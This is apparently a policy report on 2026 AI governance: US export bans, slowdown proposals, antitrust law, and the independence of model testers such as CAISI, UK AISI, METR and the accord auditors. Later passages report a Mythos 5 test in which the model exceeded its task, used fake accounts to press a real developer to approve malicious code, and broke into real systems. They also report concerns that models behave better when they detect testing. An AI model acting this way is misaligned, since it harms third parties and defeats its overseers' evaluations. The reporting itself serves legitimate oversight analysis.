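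In the settlement that followed the June ban, Anthropic promised designated parts of the US government earlier access to its models and safeguards, staff to help with testing, and its reports on attackers before publication. The company hoped the arrangement would become a template for global coordination, but it made no similar promises to US allies. In September it reportedly withheld Mythos 5.1 from Britain's testers before release, while American organisations received it, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

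Before the ban, sharing had gone quite well. A British minister told the House of Lords that UK AISI was one of only a few organisations that tested both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Its evaluation of an earlier Mythos model in April had drawn interest from many other governments. Cybersecurity professionals on both sides of the Atlantic also kept trusting each other because of years of joint operations, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*.

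The pattern is clearer if we separate testing methods, test results and access to models. Methods reveal little about what any one country can do, and even Washington and Beijing now expect to exchange them. Results are more sensitive because they describe a particular model's strengths. The United States rationed access, which hands over the capability itself. British and American testers examined the Chinese model Kimi K3 together, but neither country had a company of its own to protect in that case.

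At Evian, the G7 leaders promised "impartial evaluations and common standards" and the sharing of data (Bitter, 2026, *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*). The agreement will be a good test of whether the strategic value of evaluation results holds governments back. If it does, they will find it easier to agree on standards than to share data.

### Whose lead would a limit cost?

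When Trump agreed to the warning channel in September 2026, he also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. This is the most direct evidence that concern for their own companies makes states less willing to agree to limits. Nothing in the American-Chinese record so far would slow a company down, since warnings, test methods and keeping models from terrorists require little of either side's developers.

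The worry about losing a lead has some logic, but it depends on the kind of limit. Suppose American companies are eight months ahead, and both countries agree not to build anything more capable than today's best model for three months. American companies have to stop advancing immediately, while Chinese companies can keep improving until they reach the limit, so the lead shrinks to five months. In general, a cap lasting *T* months reduces a lead of *L* months to *L − T* months, or to zero if *T* is larger than *L*.

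If both countries stopped all frontier training for three months instead, the lead would still be eight months at the end. That should suit the leader better, but each side would have to check that the other had stopped. Satellite images can show a large data centre but not what its computers are running. In the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union could ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere because each could detect the other's explosions.

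It is hard to blame national champions for the lack of limits, because two governments with no companies to protect might still refuse a deal they couldn't verify. Washington and Beijing also distrusted each other for other reasons, including the dispute over distillation. But having companies to protect gives governments a motive to stop looking for a way to verify a deal, since better verification would make limits that hurt those companies more likely.

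Similar reasoning affects agreements that leave China out. At Evian, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind proposed an American-led alliance to set rules for AI. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* that nothing binding came of the proposal. The German Marshall Fund describes a plan that would combine binding safety standards with chip controls and exclude adversaries. Members of such a coalition could slow their own AI development and still hope to stay ahead.

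### Allies build their own

Four days after the ban, Britain's government told the Lords that it was putting £1.6 billion into sovereign AI, with £500 million going to British AI companies and the rest to hardware. In July, the European Commission published a plan that included secure access to advanced models and stronger European testing. France's domestic intelligence agency dropped the American data company Palantir for a French supplier, and its German counterpart also switched. According to Tom's Hardware, France cited the loss of Anthropic's models as a reason.

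Much of this had started before the June ban. Britain had already set up its fund, and Kendall had announced in April that Britain would work with France, Germany and Canada on AI security because the United States and China dominated the technology. The ban made existing plans more urgent and easier to justify, but European experts who all called it a wake-up call disagreed about how to respond, according to The Decoder.

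In the House of Lords, Lord Tarassenko proposed a British model that would cost "millions of pounds, not billions". That could buy a useful model for hospitals or ministries, but probably not a replacement for Mythos. The minister preferred to invest in parts of the supply chain that other countries can no longer do without. This is closer to what Hirschman's theory recommends. A country that can't end its dependence can still make the other side depend on it, as the Netherlands does with ASML's machines.

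Hedging could make safety agreements harder in two ways. First, each new national developer is another company that its government may want to exempt, as France wanted to exempt Mistral in 2023. Second, the quickest substitute for an American model is an open one, often Chinese. Alex Stamos, a security executive, told The Verge that companies were rushing to sign backup contracts with foreign suppliers of such models. Washington justified its ban on safety grounds, but the ban pushed some users towards open models, which no government can recall.

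But allies with their own developers and testers could also check American claims about a model instead of accepting them, and they would have something to offer in a negotiation. The effect on safety will depend on whether they use this expertise to demand better tests or merely to catch up.

### Asking the government for a slowdown

On 28 July 2026, less than a month after the ban ended, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. The signatories wanted the government to be more involved with the industry because no company can make its rivals slow down.

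Amodei's November proposals depend on the government for the same reason. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* called for government power to block risky training, mandatory risk assessments, and outside evaluators working inside the laboratories. It also proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, though Amodei opposes a general pause.

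One company can do fairly little alone. Anthropic said in the same essay that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Other companies and most of Anthropic keep working during such a delay.

A law could make all American developers wait, but not Chinese ones. By the arithmetic above, each 90-day wait could shorten the American lead by up to three months, though probably by less, because it restricts only one use of a model. The government would have to accept that loss, believe the lead was large enough to absorb it, or get China to impose the same wait. Only the last option requires a treaty, which a government would have to sign.

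Allies might reasonably be nervous about giving more power to the administration that cut them off in June. On the night of the ban, Anthropic responded that a government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A statute requiring such a process would protect a foreign hospital better than a letter from the commerce secretary. But American officials would still make the decision, and Amodei's outline does not give allies a vote.

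### The antitrust obstacle

Without a new law, AI companies that agreed to slow development together could be taken to court. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise to delay better products closely resembles a cartel's promise to limit supply. A safety aim may be a weak defence, since American courts have generally judged agreements by their effect on competition, not by the merit of their other purposes.

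The first lawsuit came on 18 September 2026, when chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, arguing that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press. The case looks weak. American law generally protects competitors who jointly ask the government for legislation, even if it would benefit them, and several chief executives can hold the same opinion without making a deal. Evidence of private promises to wait would make the case much stronger.

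Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover talks about safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Both positions are defensible, because companies can probably share test methods or warnings about attacks without much legal risk, but jointly deciding when to train the next model is far riskier legally. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the issue in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

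The Defense Production Act, which officials threatened to use against Anthropic in February, may already give the government a way to let companies agree on a slowdown. It allows the president to approve voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence, and companies that follow such an agreement have a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this procedure in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. Using it again would be quicker than passing a new law, but the government would first have to find that a slowdown served national defence, and it has argued roughly the opposite since 2025.

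Any such protection would also make the companies more dependent on the officials who granted it. The US government gave oil companies antitrust immunity in the 1950s in return for joining its Iranian consortium, and an administration could likewise withhold approval from a developer that had refused a military contract. American immunity would not bind the European Commission, which enforces its own ban on cartels and would have to decide whether a slowdown agreed in Washington was lawful in Europe. A statute ordering every developer to wait would avoid most of these problems, because companies obeying it would need no agreement with their rivals.

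## Who tests the models, and who controls the testers

Any agreement to slow AI development would need someone to check that the companies were complying, and few people are qualified to do that. They work for a small number of public bodies and private groups, nearly all of which depend on a government or an AI company for something essential.

### Six parts of independence

Independence is easier to judge when we divide it into parts that outsiders can check:

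1. **Appointment and dismissal:** Who can hire and fire the tester's head, and must they give a reason?
2. **Funding:** Who sets the budget, and could they cut it after an unwelcome result?
3. **Access to models:** Can the tester insist on examining a model, or does it need permission?
4. **Choice of what to test:** Who picks the models and the dangers to look for?
5. **Freedom to publish:** Can anyone stop or change a report?
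6. **Conflicting duties:** Does the tester also have to promote an industry, help a spy agency or win customers?

Each question applies to governments as well as companies, because testers who no longer depend on companies, like the auditors in the Gujarat trial, may still depend on the state.

Gaining independence in one respect can reduce it in another. A team that works inside a company sees far more than an outsider does, but the company can remove it. An independent tester can also be bad at the job. Still, a tester without access to a model can find very little, and one that can't publish can inform only the people who control the tester.

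### CAISI's first year

CAISI has had its dual mandate to test models and resist foreign regulation since Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the unit's new name on 3 June 2025. He also told it to help "ensure U.S. dominance of international AI standards" (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025).

Lutnick told CAISI to measure the capabilities of both American and foreign models, but to look for backdoors and "malign foreign influence" only in adversaries' models. That makes some sense, because a hostile government has more reason to hide something in a model that Americans use. But a European ministry might have the same concerns about an American model, and nobody has told CAISI to investigate them.

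In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns as head of CAISI after four days in the job. Burns was a former researcher at Anthropic, which the administration was then fighting in court. MeriTalk cites a *Washington Post* report that the White House acted once it realised where he had worked.

There is a reasonable case for keeping a recent Anthropic employee out of a job testing Anthropic's models, but the government could have barred Burns only from decisions about the company. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, kept his post although he had led alignment research at OpenAI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. Whatever the reason, Burns's successor knew that the White House could end the appointment within a week.

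In May the Commerce Department deleted a section of its website about CAISI's agreements to test models from xAI, Google and Microsoft. It gave no explanation. According to Transformer's sources, CAISI kept testing frontier models, so the agreements may have survived. But outsiders lost an official record of which companies had agreed to testing.

### The order to stop publishing

In early June, administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out Trump's new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites the *Wall Street Journal*, which named Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of those officials. CAISI could keep testing models and sharing the results inside the government.

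The instruction came as officials grew more worried that advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. A detailed report might show an attacker which model to use and what to ask it. The executive order had also set up a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities, so it would have been odd for CAISI to publish what another agency was classifying.

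These are good reasons to withhold details, but weaker reasons to stop every report. A tester can publish its methods, a rough level of risk and whether the safeguards worked without explaining how to carry out an attack. Britain's institute has published scores for American models, including Mythos, so American secrecy protects less than it might seem.

The order also gave more influence to the National Security Agency (NSA), which has its own conflict of interest. Its director now decides when to share the classified assessments with developers and researchers. The NSA reportedly uses Mythos in its own operations, so it has a reason to keep some of the model's abilities secret. NIST, which houses CAISI, had already lost foreign cryptographers' trust by relying on the NSA.

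Members of both parties in Congress objected. On 26 June, Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science office. Budd supported the NSA's involvement but asked the two officials to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help American researchers, and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

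In August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked Lutnick to justify Burns's removal, the deleted web page and the blocked reports. In his letter (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026), Khanna also complained that CAISI had stopped publishing tests of whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party propaganda. Under Trump's AI Action Plan, CAISI was supposed to do that research and publish it as appropriate.

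Both men wanted CAISI to publish more, largely because its reports were useful against China. Neither emphasized reports about American models, which matter most to allies.

### What CAISI published after June

The ban was not total. On 23 July, CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, released *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), about a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot. It appears to be the only assessment of a particular model that CAISI published between the June order and early December, although CAISI also released a draft guide to measuring uplift.

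The assessment relied on two tests. In the first, ExploitBench, a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32%, while GLM-5.2, previously the best open model at hacking, scored 24%. But Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, at which an attacker can run any code on the victim's computer. The strongest models reached that stage on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

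In the second test, The Last Ones, a model attacks a simulated company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The two most reliable models had completed it in six and seven out of ten.

UK AISI and CAISI described the results as preliminary. The simulated network had no active defenders, and its designers had deliberately left a way in. With only ten attempts, one success is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

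The testers also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. They had no comparable result for the American models, because they had switched off those models' safeguards to measure their full abilities. That was a sensible way to compare abilities, but it means the report can't show which models had better safeguards.

Lutnick promoted the report on social media as evidence that the United States still led in frontier AI. The findings supported him, but he had given CAISI the duty to defend American technology and was now using its safety test to advertise that technology.

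CAISI had also focused on Chinese models in its public evaluations before the ban. These included evaluations of DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and May 2026 and of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. In 2024, under its old name, it had joined its British counterpart in publishing tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

Selective publication can mislead people even if every report is accurate. If a tester finds serious weaknesses in four out of ten American models and four out of ten Chinese ones, but publishes only the Chinese results, the public hears about four seriously flawed Chinese models and no American ones.

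Nobody can recall an open model like Kimi K3, and the government could cite this as a reason to warn the public. It is a good reason to publish the Kimi K3 report, but it doesn't explain the silence about American models that anyone can pay to use.

A wish to make China look bad doesn't explain everything either, since the missing propaganda tests would also have made it look bad. The testers may have had little time, and they said that the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run. The administration may also have wanted to avoid irritating Beijing before the autumn talks, but that is a guess.

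### Under the White House

CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned three days before the Kimi K3 report came out. A Commerce Department official told Axios that Fall's appointment had always been temporary, and the department expected to name a successor within weeks. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, took over as acting director. Khanna cited reports that the White House had forced Fall out. The official explanation may be true, but CAISI still had no permanent director in November.

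On 8 November the Associated Press reported that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), relies on two anonymous former officials. The White House did not answer specific questions about the unit.

Critics feared that officials would alter or bury findings to help the technology industry. Others thought that working closer to the president could bring CAISI more attention and money. Both could happen, but the lack of written rules is a problem in itself, because outsiders can't tell who is allowed to change a report or whether anyone has.

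CAISI had little influence to begin with. According to Transformer, it played only a small part in the decisions to block Anthropic's models and delay GPT-5.6. Its staff seem to have tested the Anthropic model days before the ban, but presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders fought over what to do. Neither the government nor the companies were legally required to listen to the testers, so officials could ignore a finding rather than suppress it.

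The pressure on CAISI came mainly from politicians and security officials, so these events do not look like companies capturing their overseer. OpenAI had publicly asked for a stronger CAISI, and the White House removed Burns because he had worked at an AI company.

Congress gives CAISI $10 million a year, and a government loan brought its funding to about $15 million in 2026. A House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write CAISI's duties into law and raise its funding to $20 million. That would make CAISI harder to abolish, but it would not stop the White House from choosing its director. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has operated under a statute since 1974, but a president still pushed it towards promoting nuclear power.

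Some lawmakers have discussed moving CAISI from the Commerce Department, whose main purpose is economic growth, to the Department of Energy, State or War. The Department of War would be an awkward place for a neutral tester, because it has been trying to exclude one of the companies that CAISI tests.

### Britain's institute

Formally, UK AISI is not much more independent than CAISI, since it is also part of a government department and relies on companies to grant access voluntarily. Its leaders also have close ties to the government. The chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and the interim director who took over in September 2025 came from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency.

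But the British institute has more money and a better record. According to Transformer, it has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. OpenAI's technical documents for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities that UK AISI had found and none from CAISI. The institute also has more influence at home, where it works with regulators and the National Cyber Security Centre.

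The institute publishes results on American models by name. In one evaluation, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of its hardest hacking tasks and Mythos solved 68.6%, according to Digital Today. GPT-5.5 also completed The Last Ones in two of ten attempts. None of the models broke into a simulated industrial control system.

UK AISI has sometimes explained how it chose which models to test. For a comparison of open and closed models, it picked GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro because each was a candidate for the best open model at hacking when it came out. But it can choose only from the closed models that companies agree to provide.

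A test of Mythos 5 is the best evidence that the institute will publish awkward findings. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes how testers switched off the model's cyber safeguards, deliberately left it connected to the internet and asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the task and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

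UK AISI published a report on the incident on 4 August. The report embarrassed both Anthropic and the institute, whose standard test set-up had given the model its internet connection. The institute has since changed that practice. In October, the institute and Anthropic each published a further analysis, and they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because the models could tell they were being tested.

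Anthropic reportedly withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI in September, a month after the incident report. The reason was more likely Anthropic's promise of earlier access for the US government after the June ban than a wish to punish the institute for its candour. The company also kept working with the institute on the October analyses. Whatever the reason, the institute had no right to insist on access.

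The British government's delayed AI bill was supposed to make the companies' voluntary testing promises legally binding and give the institute more distance from government. Ministers postponed the bill, partly to stay in line with Washington, and so left the institute dependent on American companies' goodwill.

UK AISI has no written duty to defend British companies against foreign rules. But its parent department tries to attract AI investment, much of it from the companies whose models the institute tests. A minister negotiating for a new data centre might want a critical report delayed.

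### The EU AI Office

The AI Office is the only one of the three public bodies that can demand access to a model, so it doesn't need a developer's goodwill to keep that access.

The EU's AI Office is less independent of politicians because it is part of the European Commission, which also negotiates trade deals. The trade commissioner has already delayed a competition fine on Google during talks with Washington. When the Commission set up the Office in 2024, it also gave the Office the task of supporting European AI development, so the EU's tester has a dual mandate too. American companies could fairly ask whether it will be as strict with France's Mistral as with OpenAI.

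The AI Act provides one useful protection by letting the panel of scientists that advises the AI Office formally alert the Office to a dangerous model. The panel's members must be independent of AI developers. An alert doesn't force the Office to act, but it makes it harder to claim that nobody had noticed the danger.

The Act also requires officials to protect trade secrets, so the Office may not be able to publish everything it learns. Its evaluation unit is small, its enforcement powers are only four months old, and nobody yet knows how it will handle a damaging result.

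### METR inside Anthropic

Private groups also test the models. METR, a California nonprofit, evaluates what models can do and reviews companies' risk reports. Its work with Anthropic shows how much such evaluations depend on the terms of access.

On 20 October METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that catastrophic harm from misaligned models was unlikely as of July. The reviewers thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do such harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

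METR's reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report and ran no tests of their own. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) also disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and METR made only minor changes after the company commented. The limited access was still useful, because examples that Anthropic left out of the public report led METR to conclude that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

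When a company can veto reviews, readers see only the ones it allowed. METR's record suggests that Anthropic did not use this power to block criticism in general. In May, METR (2026) had already published its view that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion.

Anthropic then changed the terms and began giving a METR team "employee-like access", as it announced on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news article, reports that the team's six members use company hardware and office space and that Anthropic has no veto over their risk analysis.

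With fuller access, METR carried out a more ambitious study. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews. METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

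But the public could not see much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers. METR could still state its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence missing. This is better than a veto because readers at least know that evidence was removed.

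METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In August the company had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic was less certain and considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from numbers in that version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought the models might already have passed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

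Having to show records to outsiders can also lead a company to find its own mistakes. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three cases in which its models had broken into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August, while collecting material for METR, staff discovered a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

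Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too small, its staff are too close to Anthropic's, and Anthropic can take away any authority it has granted. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it works in a building that also hosts some of them.

Gyges is right that METR has little power over Anthropic. It can't fine the company or stop a release, and no law appears to prevent Anthropic from ending the arrangement. But METR's published criticisms count against the idea that it is too friendly to be useful. Its November reports, which came out after Gyges wrote, included a finding less reassuring than the company's public account.

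AI researcher Ajeya Cotra points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. This problem would remain even if evaluators were perfectly independent. An auditor's signature on a company's accounts is useful partly because other accountants would apply the same rules. When experts still disagree about how to interpret the evidence, an evaluator's verdict can't replace it, so other experts need to see the evidence itself.

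### The auditors in the White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the accord is a single page. The companies promised "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by their boards.

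Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The accord has no legal force (Euronews, *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves*, 2026). Amodei called it only "a start", and the text leaves room for later laws.

The White House has since added deadlines. On 3 December it said the six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters. But the minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before they know which standards to apply. As of early November, the administration had not said how it would check whether the companies were keeping their promises.

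The accord leaves the companies to hire their own auditors, as factories did under the old system in Gujarat. An AI company that dislikes a strict auditor could look for a more lenient one. Large audit firms may also hope to sell the company other services.

Anthropic's own conditions say that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its autumn study, although it accepted free use of the company's models, mostly to analyse data. Anthropic also named as evaluators SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture has a commercial partnership with Anthropic, so it is less clear that it meets the conditions. The conditions are sensible, but they are meant to restrain Anthropic, and Anthropic decides whether an evaluator meets them.

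A common fund like the one in Gujarat would not need a large staff. METR's autumn study took roughly 28 weeks of one person's work, so repeating it four times a year at all six companies would take about 14 full-time specialists. A full safety audit would need more people, and 14 experts who understand frontier models are hard to find. But cost alone is not a convincing reason to let each company choose its own auditor.

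A government could also choose the auditors or limit who may do the work. A draft American bill, the Great American AI Act, would require frontier companies to use a private auditor licensed by CAISI. Licensing would exclude obviously unqualified firms, but if CAISI answers to the White House, officials could also threaten the licence of an auditor whose findings they disliked. Private testers would then have the same problem as CAISI.

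European rules give outside evaluators some support. The EU's code of practice calls for developers of the riskiest models to use independent external evaluators unless the model is similar to one already known to be safe or no suitable evaluator is available. The developer still chooses the evaluator, but the AI Office can ask how it did so and can order its own evaluation if the answer is unsatisfactory.

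The table compares the five arrangements as they stood in early December 2026.

| | CAISI | UK AISI | EU AI Office | METR at Anthropic | Accord auditors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment and dismissal | White House removed a head after four days | Government department | European Commission | METR runs itself, but Anthropic can end its access | Companies hire them |
| Funding | US government, about $15 million in 2026 | British government, almost six times as much | EU budget | No payment from Anthropic, but free use of its models | Companies, unless a new system replaces this one |
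| Access to models | Voluntary | Voluntary, reportedly refused for Mythos 5.1 | Legal right, with fines for refusal | Very deep, but Anthropic can withdraw it | Depends on each company |
| Choice of what to test | Government sets priorities | Institute chooses from what companies provide | Office chooses, and scientists can raise alarms | Depends on its agreement with Anthropic | Standards for internal controls due in January 2027 |
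| Freedom to publish | Paused in June, with one known exception about a Chinese model | Has published awkward findings about American models | Must protect trade secrets, no record yet | No veto since October, but large redactions | Unclear |
| Conflicting duties | Must resist foreign regulation of American technology | Parent department seeks AI investment | Must also support European AI | Social ties to AI companies | May want more business from the company |
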